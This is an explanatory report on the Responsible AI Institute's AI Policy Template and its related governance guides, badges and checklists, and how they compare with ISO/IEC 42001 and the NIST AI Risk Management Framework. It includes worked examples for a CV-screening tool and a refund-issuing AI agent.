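# The Responsible AI Institute's AI policy template and governance toolkits for companies

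## The institute, company AI policies and the two standards

The Responsible AI Institute (RAI Institute) is a nonprofit in Austin, Texas, that publishes documents companies can adapt to govern their own use of artificial intelligence. The best known is its AI Policy Template, a model policy that it launched in June 2024. It supplements the template with guides, checklists and lists of controls (specific measures meant to reduce a risk, such as testing a system before release). Companies that use these documents usually want to write down who may do what with AI and to show customers, boards or regulators that their rules match an externally recognised standard. The two most important here are the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems.

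### The institute and its members

The institute says it was founded in 2016. It was first called AI Global, and it announced its new name on the day it opened a trial version of a certification system for AI. A charity listing, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Institute*, gives May 2020 as the date of establishment, which probably refers to a legal or tax registration rather than the start of its work. The organisation is small. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) puts its 2024 revenue at $1.74 million and its staff at fewer than 50. It is funded by annual memberships, partnerships and private foundations, according to its *Frequently asked questions* from spring 2025.

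Individuals can join the Responsible AI Institute for free by opening an account on its online community, the RAI Hub, while companies pay by tier. In April 2025 the institute named its tiers Steward, Advocate and Leader. By June 2026 it had three new tiers, starting with "Standard Enterprise", and counted KPMG, IBM, PwC, Deloitte and Mastercard in its community. The institute aims its offer at people responsible for AI in large organisations. Its *Practical support for responsible AI governance* lists chief risk officers, general counsel and heads of AI, along with consultancies that want to cite a nonprofit's standard in their client work.

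The Responsible AI Institute has published very different membership figures. Older pages gave a figure of more than 500, the spring 2025 FAQ listed "over 34,000 members and collaborators", and the home page in December 2026 lists 3.2K members. These figures almost certainly count different things. "Collaborators" presumably covers many more people than "members", and the 3,200 very likely includes free individual accounts. If all 3,200 were paying companies, the institute's total 2024 revenue would average about $540 per company, which seems low for corporate dues. The figure of 500 may have counted organisations, but the institute does not define it. None of the three figures shows how many companies use the template.

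### What counts as an AI policy

An AI policy is a company's internal document setting its rules and responsibilities for developing, buying, using and selling AI. Companies use the word "policy" loosely, and several different things share the name or are closely related. An imaginary insurer that uses AI to sort claims can serve as an example.

- A list of principles might include "We treat claimants fairly when we use AI." This commits the insurer to a value, but it gives nobody a task.
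- An acceptable-use rule might read "Employees may not paste medical records into a public chatbot." This governs how staff handle AI tools and leaves aside the systems that the insurer builds or buys.
- An AI policy might read "No claims system goes live until the review committee approves it, and the head of claims answers for it afterwards." Here there is a decision, someone who takes it and someone who is responsible for the result.
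- A management system is the activity that keeps such rules working. The committee meets, an internal audit finds that two systems skipped approval, and management changes the purchasing process so that it does not happen again.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a company's whole management system, of which the policy is one component. A template can supply the policy's wording, but the company has to build and run the system itself.

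### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI-based products or services. The text, ISO's *Information technology* (2023), shares its clause structure with the ISO standards for quality and information security, so a company that already follows one of those will recognise most of the headings.

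ISO's definition of a policy is thin: the intentions and direction of an organisation, as its top management formally expresses them. Clause 5.2, which covers the AI policy, is correspondingly short. Top management has to establish a policy that

- suits the purpose of the organisation,
- provides a framework for setting AI objectives,
- includes a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and
- includes a commitment to keep improving the AI management system.

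The organisation must also document the policy, refer in it to other relevant company policies, communicate it internally and make it available to interested parties "as appropriate".

Very little of this is specific to AI. Clause 5.2 doesn't list forbidden uses or require a fairness test or review committee, and a careful drafter could satisfy it in a page. The substantive requirements are in the planning clauses. Under clause 6.1.2, the company sets up a risk assessment in line with its policy, which has to consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the company. Under clause 6.1.3, it decides which controls it needs, checks them against a reference list in Annex A to make sure it hasn't missed any necessary ones, and writes a "statement of applicability" justifying what it included and left out. Clause 6.1.4 adds a separate assessment of how a system could affect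 people, including through foreseeable misuse.

Annex A has three controls on the AI policy, grouped as A.2. Under them, the organisation documents a policy for developing or using AI systems, works out where its aims for AI affect its other policies or where those policies apply to its aims, and reviews the AI policy at planned intervals, or sooner if needed. Annex B gives guidance on putting these controls into practice. Another control, A.3.2, covers the allocation of roles and responsibilities. A company may exclude an Annex A control if it can justify the exclusion. It cannot exclude clause 5.2, which is in the body of the standard, so a company that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 always has an AI policy of some kind.

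ISO did not revise ISO/IEC 42001 in 2025, and there is no sign of a revision in 2026 either. Its committee's project list from mid-2026 shows the standard as published, with no amendment under way, and a guide to implementing it (ISO/IEC 42003) at an early stage. Newer dates in sales catalogues can mislead. The European standards body CEN approved the text in March 2026 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, and the European edition of ISO's *Information technology* (2023) carries a notice that CEN did so "without any modification". A supplier that advertises conformity with the "2026" version is therefore working to the 2023 requirements.

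### What the NIST AI RMF recommends

NIST released version 1.0 of its framework for voluntary use on January 26, 2023, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework has four functions. Govern covers the organisation's policies, culture and lines of responsibility. Map covers establishing where and how a system will operate and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing, analysing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers deciding which to act on and doing so. Govern applies at every stage, according to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), while an organisation can apply the other three to particular systems at particular points in their life.

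NIST phrases the contents of each function as outcomes, meaning conditions that an organisation should reach. Three groups of Govern outcomes bear most directly on a company's policy:

- Govern 1 concerns policies and procedures. The organisation understands and documents its legal obligations, sets its level of risk management by its tolerance for risk, plans regular reviews and keeps an inventory of its AI systems. It also builds the characteristics of trustworthy AI into its policies. NIST's list of these runs from validity, safety and security to transparency, explainability, privacy and the management of harmful bias.
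- Govern 2 concerns accountability. The organisation documents roles and lines of communication, trains its staff and partners, and has its executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk.
- Govern 6 concerns third parties. The organisation has policies for the risks that come with other firms' software, data and models, including infringement of intellectual property, and a fallback for when a high-risk outside system fails.

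In the much more detailed companion Playbook, a collection of suggested actions, NIST makes fifteen suggestions for AI risk policies. They include defining key terms, describing how the company tests and validates models, setting how often it monitors and audits them, protecting whistleblowers, and testing incident response plans. Another is to verify that the policies cover third-party systems and those already in use, which matters for companies that buy most of their AI. NIST also advises naming a person or team to maintain the AI inventory, and it prefers an inventory of all systems to one of only high-risk systems. It describes the common method of scoring risk, which combines the estimated impact of a harm with its likelihood (risk ≈ impact × likelihood) and places the result on a company-wide scale, such as red, amber and green.

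The Playbook gives someone drafting a policy from scratch far more to work with than clause 5.2 of the ISO standard does, but every item in the Playbook is optional. The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the framework as non-binding, and organisations can adopt as much or as little of it as they like.

Unlike the ISO standard, the NIST framework is under revision. Version 1.0 is still current, but in its July 2025 AI Action Plan the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST plans to update the Playbook after the framework. It has also been adding profiles, which apply the framework to a particular technology or sector. It published one for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026.

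An executive order of September 29, 2026 directs federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. NIST's topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. A company whose policy cites Govern outcomes by number should check those references once the revised framework appears.

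### Certificates and badges

NIST issues no certificate for its AI RMF, so when a company says it follows the framework, customers have to trust the claim or pay someone to check it. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements that an auditor can check, and a company can be certified against it. ISO leaves the auditing to certification bodies, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The US accreditation body ANAB opened its programme for the standard in January 2024, and its parent organisation, ANSI, has reported that 15 certification bodies applied. UKAS is the accreditation body in Britain, and BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* describes BSI as the first certifier accredited by UKAS for the standard. Certifiers are not supposed to help build what they audit. DQS, itself a certification body, argues that this independence gives a certificate its value. The certificate covers the management system and does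 not guarantee that any particular AI product is accurate or safe.

The RAI Institute once set out to certify AI systems themselves. The agenda for its 2021 talk, *Adopting Responsible AI in Practice*, included an item on building a certification mark. In an April 2024 press release, the institute described itself as a provider of conformity assessments, benchmarks and certifications (Responsible AI Institute, 2024). Certification seems to have been more of a plan than a service, since its membership page from the same month, *Join Visionary Leaders*, listed the certification programme as "under-development".

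In February 2025, the Responsible AI Institute announced in *From Policy to Practice* that it was expanding beyond policy advocacy into verification, badging and benchmarking, citing regulatory shifts and the rise of AI agents among its reasons. In April it introduced badges based on more than 1,100 controls and 17 standards and guidelines, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF. The reviews cover both individual systems and the organisation behind them. As of December 2026, the institute's home page gives the number of controls as more than 1,700. The institute also says there that it issues "badges, not certifications" and is not a compliance auditor.

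Other pages on the site kept the older description for some time. In June 2026 the membership page still offered "certification pathways", and in August the Responsible AI Institute's *Who We Are* still listed certifications among its offerings. Purdue University's partner page, *Responsible AI Institute*, also has the older description. Anyone who learned about the institute from these pages could easily mistake a badge for a certificate.

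An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and the institute's badge carry different weight for a customer or regulator. For the certificate, one body wrote the requirements, another audited the company and a third vetted the auditor. For the badge, the institute both sets the requirements and assesses companies against them, calling itself "the standard-setter and the verifier". Those companies can also be its paying members, and its home page mentions no accreditation body above it. Unlike the certificate, though, a badge can apply to particular AI systems. In November 2026 the institute was publicising badges earned by Blackbaud, which makes software for nonprofits and schools, for work spanning generative AI, machine learning and AI agents. A supplier whose contract requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification still has to go to a certification body.

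## What the AI Policy Template contains and how it maps to the standards

### The model policy that came first

On December 7, 2023, six months before it launched the template, the Responsible AI Institute (2023) announced three RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Effectiveness) Benchmarks. The LLM Hallucinations Benchmark assessed the risk that a large language model makes things up. The Vendor Alignment Benchmark compared a supplier's AI policies with those of its customer. The Corporate AI Policy Benchmark scored a company's existing policy by comparing it with the institute's Model Enterprise AI Policy.

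The model policy is a list of requirements. Shih and Shankar, in *RAISE Corporate AI Policy Benchmark Methodology*, describe how to compare another policy with it:

1. Each requirement belongs to one of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and within that to a narrower "Key Objective". Under "Valid & Reliable", for instance, objective 1.1 concerns whether data are relevant and representative, and objective 1.2 whether they are accurate.
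2. Each requirement also belongs to one subcategory of NIST's four functions, such as Govern 1.1.
3. A reviewer gives the company's policy one point for each requirement it meets and zero for each it misses.
4. The score for a characteristic or function is the share of its requirements that the policy meets. If 20 requirements concern privacy and the policy meets 12, it scores 60% on privacy.
5. The company receives a list of the requirements it missed, and members can object if they think the result is wrong.

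Shih and Shankar hold that an AI system is only as responsible as its most weakly implemented characteristic, which is a good reason to keep the seven scores separate. A policy that scored 90% on six characteristics and 10% on safety would average 79%, which would hide the gap in safety. The scoring is also crude because it counts minor requirements as much as major ones, though Shih and Shankar expected to add weights later. It measures only the policy's text, so a company that copied the model policy word for word would score 100% even if it had never tested its AI systems.

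The institute planned to open the benchmarks to all members in the second quarter of 2024. Its summary of that quarter covers the template and several other releases but does not mention the benchmarks. The OECD's *RAISE Benchmarks*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI tools, still lists them as being in private preview.

The institute has not said that the AI Policy Template is a renamed version of the Model Enterprise AI Policy, and its launch announcement for the template doesn't mention the earlier document. The two also differ in structure. The model policy follows NIST's characteristics, while the template is organised by company functions such as data management and procurement, and also draws on ISO/IEC 42001. The same small organisation wrote both within about six months, so they probably share some material, but the model policy's requirement-by-requirement mapping to NIST may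 not apply to the template.

### The launch and the missing revision

The Responsible AI Institute (2024) launched the template on June 6, 2024 as a "plug-and-play" document that companies in any industry could adapt quickly. To show the need for it, the institute cited four figures without naming their sources:

- 97% of organisations were actively engaging with AI.
- 74% already had generative AI in production.
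- 74% lacked a comprehensive, organisation-wide approach to responsible AI.
- 44% of companies using AI were developing ethical AI policies.

The first three match Qlik's *ESG Research Unveils Critical Gaps in Responsible AI Practices Across Industries* almost word for word. Qlik, a data software company, sponsored the study, and the research firm Enterprise Strategy Group carried it out. The fourth matches IBM's *Data Suggests Growth in Enterprise Adoption of AI* (2024), for which the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 8,584 IT professionals in November 2023.

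The two surveys are hard to reconcile. In the IBM survey, only 42% of IT professionals at companies with more than 1,000 employees said their company was actively using AI, and 38% said it was implementing generative AI, about half of Qlik's figure for generative AI. The samples and definitions presumably differ, and Qlik's announcement gives no sample size. The 44% also depends on what IT managers knew about their employers' plans, and some may not have heard of a policy that the legal department was drafting. The figures make it plausible that many companies had no AI policy in early 2024, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many.

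The June version was an "initial release", and the institute took comments from members until the end of July. Hadassah Drukarch, its director of policy and delivery, said it planned to release an update in late August, but there is no sign that it did. In October the institute was still promoting the template in the words it had used in July, with no mention of a new version (Responsible AI Institute, 2024). Its review of the year, published in January, lists two new guides and a rebuilt members' site but no revised template (Responsible AI Institute, 2025). The posts it published that autumn don't include an update either.

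The download page has no version number or date, so the institute may have changed the template's text without announcing it. If the text is still that of June 2024, it predates both NIST's profile for generative AI and the institute's turn towards AI agents in 2025. A company that adapts the template should therefore record when it downloaded the text and check whether the text covers agents.

### What each part has a company decide

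The template has become easier to get since its launch. The institute's launch press release placed it inside the RAI Hub, but by July 2024 the Responsible AI Institute (2024) was describing it as "available for all to download". It is still free, but the institute shows only the first page publicly and emails the rest to people who fill in a form. This account of the template's parts therefore relies on the institute's own descriptions, which give each part's subject and purpose but don't quote its clauses. The template is probably fairly short. The institute's *AI Policy Template* page is labelled "15 min read", which would mean some 3,000 to 4,000 words if the label refers to the template itself.

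The first part covers the company's AI principles, objectives and strategy. Here management decides what it wants from AI and which values limit those aims. An objective needs more precise wording than a principle, so that someone can check whether the company met it. An example is "By December we will have tested every pricing model for unfair differences between customers."

The Responsible AI Institute's *Accelerate Responsible AI Maturity* says governance is there "for accountability and oversight". A company has to decide who approves a system, who answers for it afterwards and who can switch it off. The institute leaves the choice of people open. In an interview with the publisher Foundry, syndicated as Nordot's *Responsible AI Institute offers new AI policy template*, Drukarch recommended giving executives a role but said it need not go to the chief information officer. A chief technology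 officer or chief AI officer could also take it on, depending on the company's size and needs.

The data part is meant to serve privacy, fairness and transparency. Here the company decides which data it may use to train a system or enter into one, who checks the data's quality, and what to tell the people the data describe. Privacy and fairness can conflict. For example, a company may need data on ethnicity to find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group, even though its privacy rules discourage collecting such data. The policy should name someone to resolve these conflicts.

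The institute earlier described risk management as a process "to identify, measure, and treat AI impacts". That order is close to NIST's Map, Measure and Manage. A company has to choose a scale for rating risks, decide how much risk it will accept and say who may accept more. If it doesn't say who, the project team will probably decide for itself.

Project management applies these rules over a system's life cycle, from the first proposal to retirement. The company decides when a project must stop for approval and what evidence the team must provide. It also has to define what counts as a new project. A supplier's update can change how a tool behaves long after approval, and a policy that requires only a single approval before launch would not cover that change.

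The last part covers procurement and documentation and is meant "to manage requirements". Here a company decides what suppliers must show before it buys from them, what goes into the contract, and which records to keep and for how long.

In the Foundry interview, Drukarch said that the template offers "actionable policy statements", whereas rival templates give only the highest-level clauses. One of the two rivals Drukarch named is from the GovAI Coalition, a network of mostly US public agencies. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Policy Template* (2025), a later edition, gives this comparison some support, since it refers agencies to a separate governance manual for how to buy, develop and operate AI systems. Anyone can read the coalition's template online, but a company has to request the institute's before it can judge whether the statements are as actionable as Drukarch says.

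### Who the template is for and how to adapt it

The institute wrote the template for businesses that want one policy for the whole company. It expects them to adjust the text according to whether they "procure, develop, use and/or sell" AI systems. Most large companies do several of these, and each puts the weight on different parts:

- A company that procures AI depends on information from its suppliers, so the procurement part does most of the work. Its data rules mainly cover what it hands over to them.
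- A company that develops AI controls the training data and the tests. It needs detailed rules on data and on approval at each stage of a project.
- A company that uses AI needs rules for the people who work with the results, such as when an employee may overrule a system.
- A company that sells AI also has to decide what it tells customers about a product's limits, and how it warns them when something goes wrong.

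A policy that treats all four alike will probably require too much of one department and too little of another. For example, a retailer that only buys AI has little use for pages on training data, but it needs to know what happens when a supplier replaces the model behind a product.

"Plug-and-play" therefore overstates how ready the RAI Institute's template is to use. NAIC's *AI Policy* (2025), a template from Australia's National AI Centre, has a more realistic list of the work involved: organisations should align the statements with their own mission, fit the roles to their existing structure, use terms their staff already use and ask for feedback. The RAI Institute's template surely needs the same changes, since no outside author can know who in a company has the authority to stop a project.

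### An illustration: buying a CV-screening tool

Suppose an employer with 2,000 staff buys software that ranks job applications. It uses the tool but doesn't develop or sell it. The clauses below are invented examples of how the employer might fill in the template's procurement and risk parts. They are not the template's wording.

The procurement clauses follow the order that Cari Miller of the AI Procurement Lab recommended at a Responsible AI Institute webinar, which the institute's *How Procurement Can Shape Responsible AI* (2024) summarises. Miller advised establishing a legitimate business need first, then questioning vendors about risks, including those to the people affected, and finally writing the necessary safeguards into the contract.

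1. Before contacting suppliers, the head of recruitment records which jobs the tool will cover and what problem it should solve.
2. Each supplier provides its AI policy, its latest bias tests with the method used, and a description of the tool's intended uses and limits.
3. The contract obliges the supplier to report incidents within five working days, to announce changes to the model 30 days ahead, and to let the employer run its own tests.
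4. The purchasing department enters the tool in the company's AI inventory before anyone uses it.

The risk clauses then cover what the employer does itself:

5. Before first use, and every six months after that, the recruitment team compares how often the tool recommends applicants from different groups. If one group's rate is below 80% of another's, the team suspends the tool and informs the review committee.
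6. A recruiter reads every application that the tool ranks low before the company rejects it.
7. The head of recruitment answers for the tool's results and may switch it off at any time.

Under clause 5, if the tool recommends 60 of 200 men (30%) and 42 of 200 women (21%), the ratio is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.7. That is below the limit of 0.8, so the team has to suspend the tool. Someone then has to find out whether the tool is unfair, because the two groups of applicants may instead differ in relevant experience. In this example, the employer chose the limit. A lawyer would have to check what the law requires wherever the company hires, because a template for every industry can't cover that.

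Clause 2 is only useful if somebody can tell a good answer from a bad one. Lawson's *3 Questions to Ask When Buying AI to Assess Responsibility and Trustworthiness*, written for the institute, gives examples of both. Good signs include regular bias audits, human involvement in key decisions and documentation that the supplier adapts to the client. Bad signs include general claims without details and a supplier with no way of identifying bias. Lawson wrote this before ISO/IEC 42001 came out, but the questions still fit. Clause 4 matches the advice in AI Forum New Zealand's *Embed AI Governance in Procurement and Vendor Management* to track third-party systems in the company's own inventory. Without an entry there, the company is likely to forget the six-monthly test.

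### The parts beside the two standards

In its public descriptions, the institute doesn't match the parts of the template to particular clauses of either standard. The table pairs them by subject.

| Part of the template | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | What the company still has to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, objectives and strategy | Govern 1: policies and tolerance for risk | Clause 5.2 (AI policy), clause 6.2 (objectives) | Approval by top management, evidence of progress |
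| Governance | Govern 2: roles, training, executive responsibility | Clause 5.3 and control A.3.2 (roles) | Appointments, training records, minutes |
| Data management | Measure 2: tests, including for privacy and bias | Controls under A.7 (data for AI systems) | Records of data sources, test results |
| Risk management | Map, Measure and Manage | Clauses 6.1.2 to 6.1.4 (planning), clause 8 (carrying out the plans) | Risk and impact assessments, statement of applicability |
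| Project management | Govern 1: inventory and retirement; Manage 4: monitoring after release | Controls under A.6 (life cycle) | Approvals, test reports, monitoring logs |
| Procurement and documentation | Govern 6 and Manage 3: third parties | Controls under A.10 (suppliers and customers), clause 7.5 (documents) | Supplier reviews, signed contracts, up-to-date records |

The template touches on most of the subjects the standards cover, but that is far from meeting their requirements. The institute's wording has varied since launch, when it described the template as "informed by" both standards. The landing page from around January 2025 offered a way to "operationalize" them, and the current one, the Responsible AI Institute's *Use Our AI Policy Template to Get Started Fast*, uses both "align with" and "informed by". "Informed by" is the safest description because it means that the drafters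 drew on the standards, without implying that a company with a completed policy conforms to either.

Of the clauses in ISO/IEC 42001, a completed policy could come closest to meeting clause 5.2, which covers the AI policy itself. That clause requires commitments to meet applicable requirements and to continual improvement. A company that adapts the template should check that its final text contains both, because they are general statements that an editor could easily cut. Top management still has to adopt the policy and communicate it. The text could also cover much of the standard's requirements on roles, and many of the written policies and procedures that NIST describes under Govern 1, 2 and 6.

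Most of the standard concerns work that happens after the policy is written. Clause 8 requires the company to carry out its risk and impact assessments and keep the results. Clause 9 requires internal audits and reviews by top management at planned intervals, and clause 10 requires the company to correct what has gone wrong. A policy can require all of this, but it isn't evidence that any of it was done. AI Forum New Zealand's *Develop an AI Policy*, which recommends the institute's template as a practical starting point, likewise calls an AI policy "not a standalone solution" and lists risk assessment, human oversight and a system inventory among the things a policy needs alongside it.

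An ISO auditor assessing the employer with the CV-screening tool would read clause 5 and then ask for the last two comparisons of recommendation rates. If the recruitment team never ran them, the well-written clause makes matters worse, because it documents a rule that the company broke. The NIST framework does not require an audit, so the same gap could go unnoticed until a customer or a rejected applicant asks.

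## The guides, checklists and control lists around the template

A company that adopts the template still has to set up the committee, approval process and inventory its policy requires. The RAI Institute publishes a guide or form for most of these tasks. These documents date from different years, several are undated, and their risk and maturity scales don't always match.

### Review committees, project intake and inventories

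A company first needs someone with the authority to approve or stop a project. The Responsible AI Institute's *Best Practices for AI Governance Structures* is a guide to executive oversight and internal review committees for organisations setting up or revising their AI governance. It explains how to form a committee and evaluate projects, and includes lessons from companies that already have a committee. The institute gives no author or date, but it promoted the guide by pointing to the "recent passage" of the EU AI Act, which suggests the guide dates from 2024.

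*Operationalizing Independent Review in AI Governance*, by Viktorova and Drukarch, is another undated guide for AI practitioners that covers similar topics. It adds methods for judging a system on technical, ethical and resource grounds. According to the Responsible AI Institute, it also has a step-by-step checklist on impartiality, accountability, consultation and administration. Impartiality is easy to neglect in a small company. In the earlier CV-screening example, the head of recruitment wants the tool and answers for its results, so someone else should decide whether to approve it.

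A committee that gives every proposal the same scrutiny will soon have a backlog. The Responsible AI Institute's *AI Use Case Intake Framework* is a set of forms for sorting proposals, meant for AI teams, project leads, and risk and compliance specialists. It too has no named author or date. It contains:

- a matrix that places each proposed use in one of the EU AI Act's risk tiers,
- an assessment of data handling, privacy and security,
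- a template for assigning roles and accountability,
- a worksheet for the review committee, and
- a checklist for the team that puts the system into use.

The Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, and sets heavy requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. For chatbots and generated content, it mainly requires transparency. It leaves most other uses unregulated. The CV-screening tool would therefore go to the committee as high-risk, while a tool that summarises meeting notes would pass quickly.

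The tiers are a sensible first filter, even for a company with no business in Europe, but they concern harm to people's safety and rights. A stock-ordering system that could lose the company millions in a weekend would probably fall into the lowest tier. The company needs its own risk scale to identify financial risks like this.

Once the committee approves a use, the company has to keep track of it. Sokoloff, Drukarch and two colleagues address this problem for business leaders in *AI Inventories and Risk Management Guide*, which the institute wrote with the oil company Chevron. The guide is undated but probably appeared around February 2025, because its announcement names the same six members as a press release from that month. Sokoloff and colleagues consider an AI inventory harder to keep than an ordinary list of IT applications, because it has to record use cases, model types and data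 sources.

An IT department might list Microsoft Copilot as a single licence. But if the legal department uses it to summarise contracts and the personnel department uses it to draft performance reviews, the AI inventory needs two entries because the risks differ. Uses of general-purpose tools are difficult to track because staff can start a new one without buying anything.

### The Top-20 Controls, of which there are 15

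Each of these guides covers one job, while the Responsible AI Top-20 Controls of 2024 give an overview of them all. Leaders at Mission Control AI and Booz Allen Hamilton, which provides AI services to the US government, proposed the list because their clients wanted more concrete guidance, according to the Responsible AI Institute's *Introducing the Responsible AI Top-20 Controls*. About 75 practitioners helped with the first draft at a summit in Cambridge, England, in March 2024, and the institute became the list's steward.

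*Geoff Schaefer and Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac on AI Adoption Best Practices* (Frazier, Lefaivre Škopac and colleagues, 2024) discusses the model for the AI control list, the SANS Top 20 list of cybersecurity controls. Schaefer, who heads responsible AI at Booz Allen, once used the SANS list as acting security chief of a cryptocurrency start-up, and got a plan of work by rating the company against each control. The AI list is meant to give the same kind of plan to people in security, privacy, IT or marketing who find themselves responsible for AI.

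The 15 controls fall roughly into three groups:

- Controls 1 to 6 concern the company's own people. It should involve its executives, bring values and incentives into line, put a governance team to work, write responsible AI into job roles, involve employees and keep training them.
- Controls 7 to 11 concern risk. The company sets a risk strategy, lists its AI assets, assesses their impact, adapts its safeguards and monitors systems throughout their life.
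- Controls 12 to 15 cover suppliers, new regulation, a plan for incidents, and contact with the people whom the systems affect.

The developers deliberately left five of the list's 20 places open. They expected large technical changes within 18 months, including more capable AI agents, and wanted the first 15 entries to stay valid regardless. They kept the number 20 because it was recognisable and meant they wouldn't have to rename the list with every addition.

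Those 18 months have passed, but the institute's page still listed only 15 controls in October 2026, and there is no sign of the other five. *Tools and Guides*, the institute's July 2026 catalogue, omits the Top-20. The institute has since covered agents in separate documents, so it may no longer need the five empty places.

The titles of the controls are fairly general, although Schaefer calls the controls "extremely specific". Two companies could both report that they had involved their executives, even if one had only held a single presentation and the other had tied bonuses to safety targets. The institute describes the list as deliberately non-prescriptive, and its developers hoped to add guidance for particular industries later. Lefaivre Škopac, an independent strategist who helped develop the list, told Frazier and colleagues that nobody tests compliance with it and that standards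 such as ISO/IEC 42001 serve that purpose.

The list is most useful for finding gaps in a draft policy. For instance, its 15 items include incident response, staff training and contact with affected people, which the institute's public descriptions of the template don't mention.

### Measuring maturity

The Organizational Maturity Assessment (OMA) rates how developed a company's AI governance is. According to the Responsible AI Institute's *Accelerating Your Responsible AI Maturity*, it compares practices across the company with ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF. A separate System Lifecycle Assessment uses the NIST framework to assess individual AI systems. The company then receives recommendations and next steps.

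The Responsible AI Institute's *Our Responsible AI Maturity Model* sets out the five stages that the institute uses across its assessments:

1. **Aware:** Practices are unstructured and depend on individuals who happen to care.
2. **Active:** Some projects or departments plan and document their work.
3. **Operational:** The company standardises its processes and integrates them across departments.
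4. **Systemic:** Most of the company applies them consistently and tracks them with metrics.
5. **Transformative:** The whole company does so, measures the results statistically and volunteers for audits.

A company would be at the Active stage if its recruitment team tested its CV-screening tool but its finance department had never tested its fraud detector. It would approach the Operational stage once both departments followed the same procedure.

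When the Responsible AI Institute launched the template, it said the template aligns with the OMA and includes most of the assessment's recommendations for basic maturity. A company that adopts the template has therefore already written down much of what the assessment covers. This makes preparation easier, but a good score on the text alone proves little, as with the 2023 policy benchmark. Questions about practice, such as whether the committee has ever turned a project down, are more informative.

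The Responsible AI Institute's *Use Our 5-Minute AI Readiness Assessment to Find Your Starting Point* is a short version for people without any expertise. It gives a score and suggests either a starter toolkit, a one-to-one review or a strategy briefing. The last two presumably involve talking to the institute, so the assessment probably also helps it find new members.

The quiz relies entirely on what the person taking it believes. A manager who thinks the company has an inventory will say so, even if nobody has updated it for a year. The Responsible AI Institute's *Understand Where You Stand on AI Governance*, a guide to the maturity model, recommends using the model as a diagnostic for leadership. One way to do that is to have the heads of legal, IT and purchasing take the quiz separately, since any disagreement about whether an inventory exists would be more useful than the score.

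### The change of 2025 and RAISE Pathways

The Responsible AI Institute moved "from policy to practice" in February 2025 after a six-month review of its operations. It planned to have software do some of the work that its guides leave to a company's staff. As evidence of demand, it cited a survey by the software company LangChain in which 51% of companies had deployed AI agents and "another 78%" planned to. The two groups must overlap, since the percentages total 129%.

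The institute announced six AI agents. One of them, the Corporate AI Policy Copilot, was meant to help companies write, implement and maintain their AI policies, so it would have been a natural successor to the template. The other five were for monitoring risks, testing security, measuring carbon emissions, verifying costs and providing research.

The Copilot's rollout was due to begin in March, but by April the Responsible AI Institute had moved the start to the second quarter, with early access for selected members and partners. There is no sign that the institute ever released it, and neither the institute's June 2026 FAQ nor its July catalogue of tools mentions it. A few members may have tried an early version, but a company that wants the institute's help with drafting still gets a document.

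On February 6, the Responsible AI Institute (2025) introduced RAISE Pathways, its programme for improving and verifying a company's AI governance, with a free assessment and four tiers from "Explorer" to "Transformer". On April 22, the Responsible AI Institute (2025) launched a larger version with five levels, built on the more than 1,100 controls and 17 standards behind its badges. The standards include the EU AI Act and security standards from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. Companies could seek badges by type of system (machine learning, generative AI or agents) and by area of risk, such as security, or sustainability and cost.

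This was much longer than a list of 15. Lefaivre Škopac had explained the Top-20 partly by saying that practitioners had no time to read 58-page documents. But a company presumably needs only the controls that fit its systems, and it works through them on a self-guided platform.

By May 2026, a company could earn a badge after implementing 70% of the controls that applied to it, according to the Responsible AI Institute's *RAISE Pathways*. If 40 controls applied, 28 would be enough. Unless some controls are compulsory, the missing 12 could include the most important ones. A customer who sees the badge should therefore ask which controls the company has yet to implement.

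The levels have since changed again. The Responsible AI Institute's *Verification Badges* lists them as Foundation, Advanced, Domain-Specific and Executive. These hardly form a progression, since the third depends on a company's industry and the fourth is for its leaders. A company that reports its level should say which scale it used and when.

### A checklist for AI agents, applied to refunds

An AI agent plans tasks and carries them out through other software, with limited human input. A policy written for AI that only gives advice may not cover a system that can act. The Responsible AI Institute has two checklists for agents. One of them, the single-page *Agentic AI Risk Checklist*, helps a company find the agents it already has, rate their risk and confirm who owns them.

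In *Agentic AI Readiness Checklist for Enterprise Teams*, Rhea Saxena, the institute's technical and product lead, lists under eight headings questions that a company should answer, with evidence, before an AI agent works on its own. The checklist appears to date from 2026 and first came out in a publication for lawyers.

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to answer customers' messages and issue refunds. The right-hand column gives invented answers the shop might write down.

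| Heading | Main questions | The shop's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and boundaries | What may the agent do alone, and what may it never do? | It may refund up to €100 per order to the original payment method. It may not offer compensation or change addresses. |
| Authority and accountability | Who answers for its actions? | The head of customer service answers for refunds. Finance sets the limits. |
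| Human oversight | Which actions need approval, and does the off switch work? | An employee approves refunds above €100. Any shift leader can cut off payments, and the team tests the switch monthly. |
| Data access | What can it see, and who reviews its permissions? | It sees orders and messages but no full card numbers. IT reviews its access every quarter. |
| Tools and third parties | Which suppliers are involved, and who tracks changes? | The shop lists the model supplier and the payment provider. Both must announce changes in advance. |
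| Testing and change | How did the company test it, and what triggers a new test? | The team runs 500 past cases and a set of messages written to trick the agent. It repeats them after any change to the model, instructions, tools or limits. |
| Logging | Can someone reconstruct a decision? | The shop records the message, the order data, the rule and the amount for each refund. |
| Incidents and reassessment | How does the company notice a problem, and what follows? | Payments stop if refunds reach €10,000 in a day. The review committee decides when to restart. |

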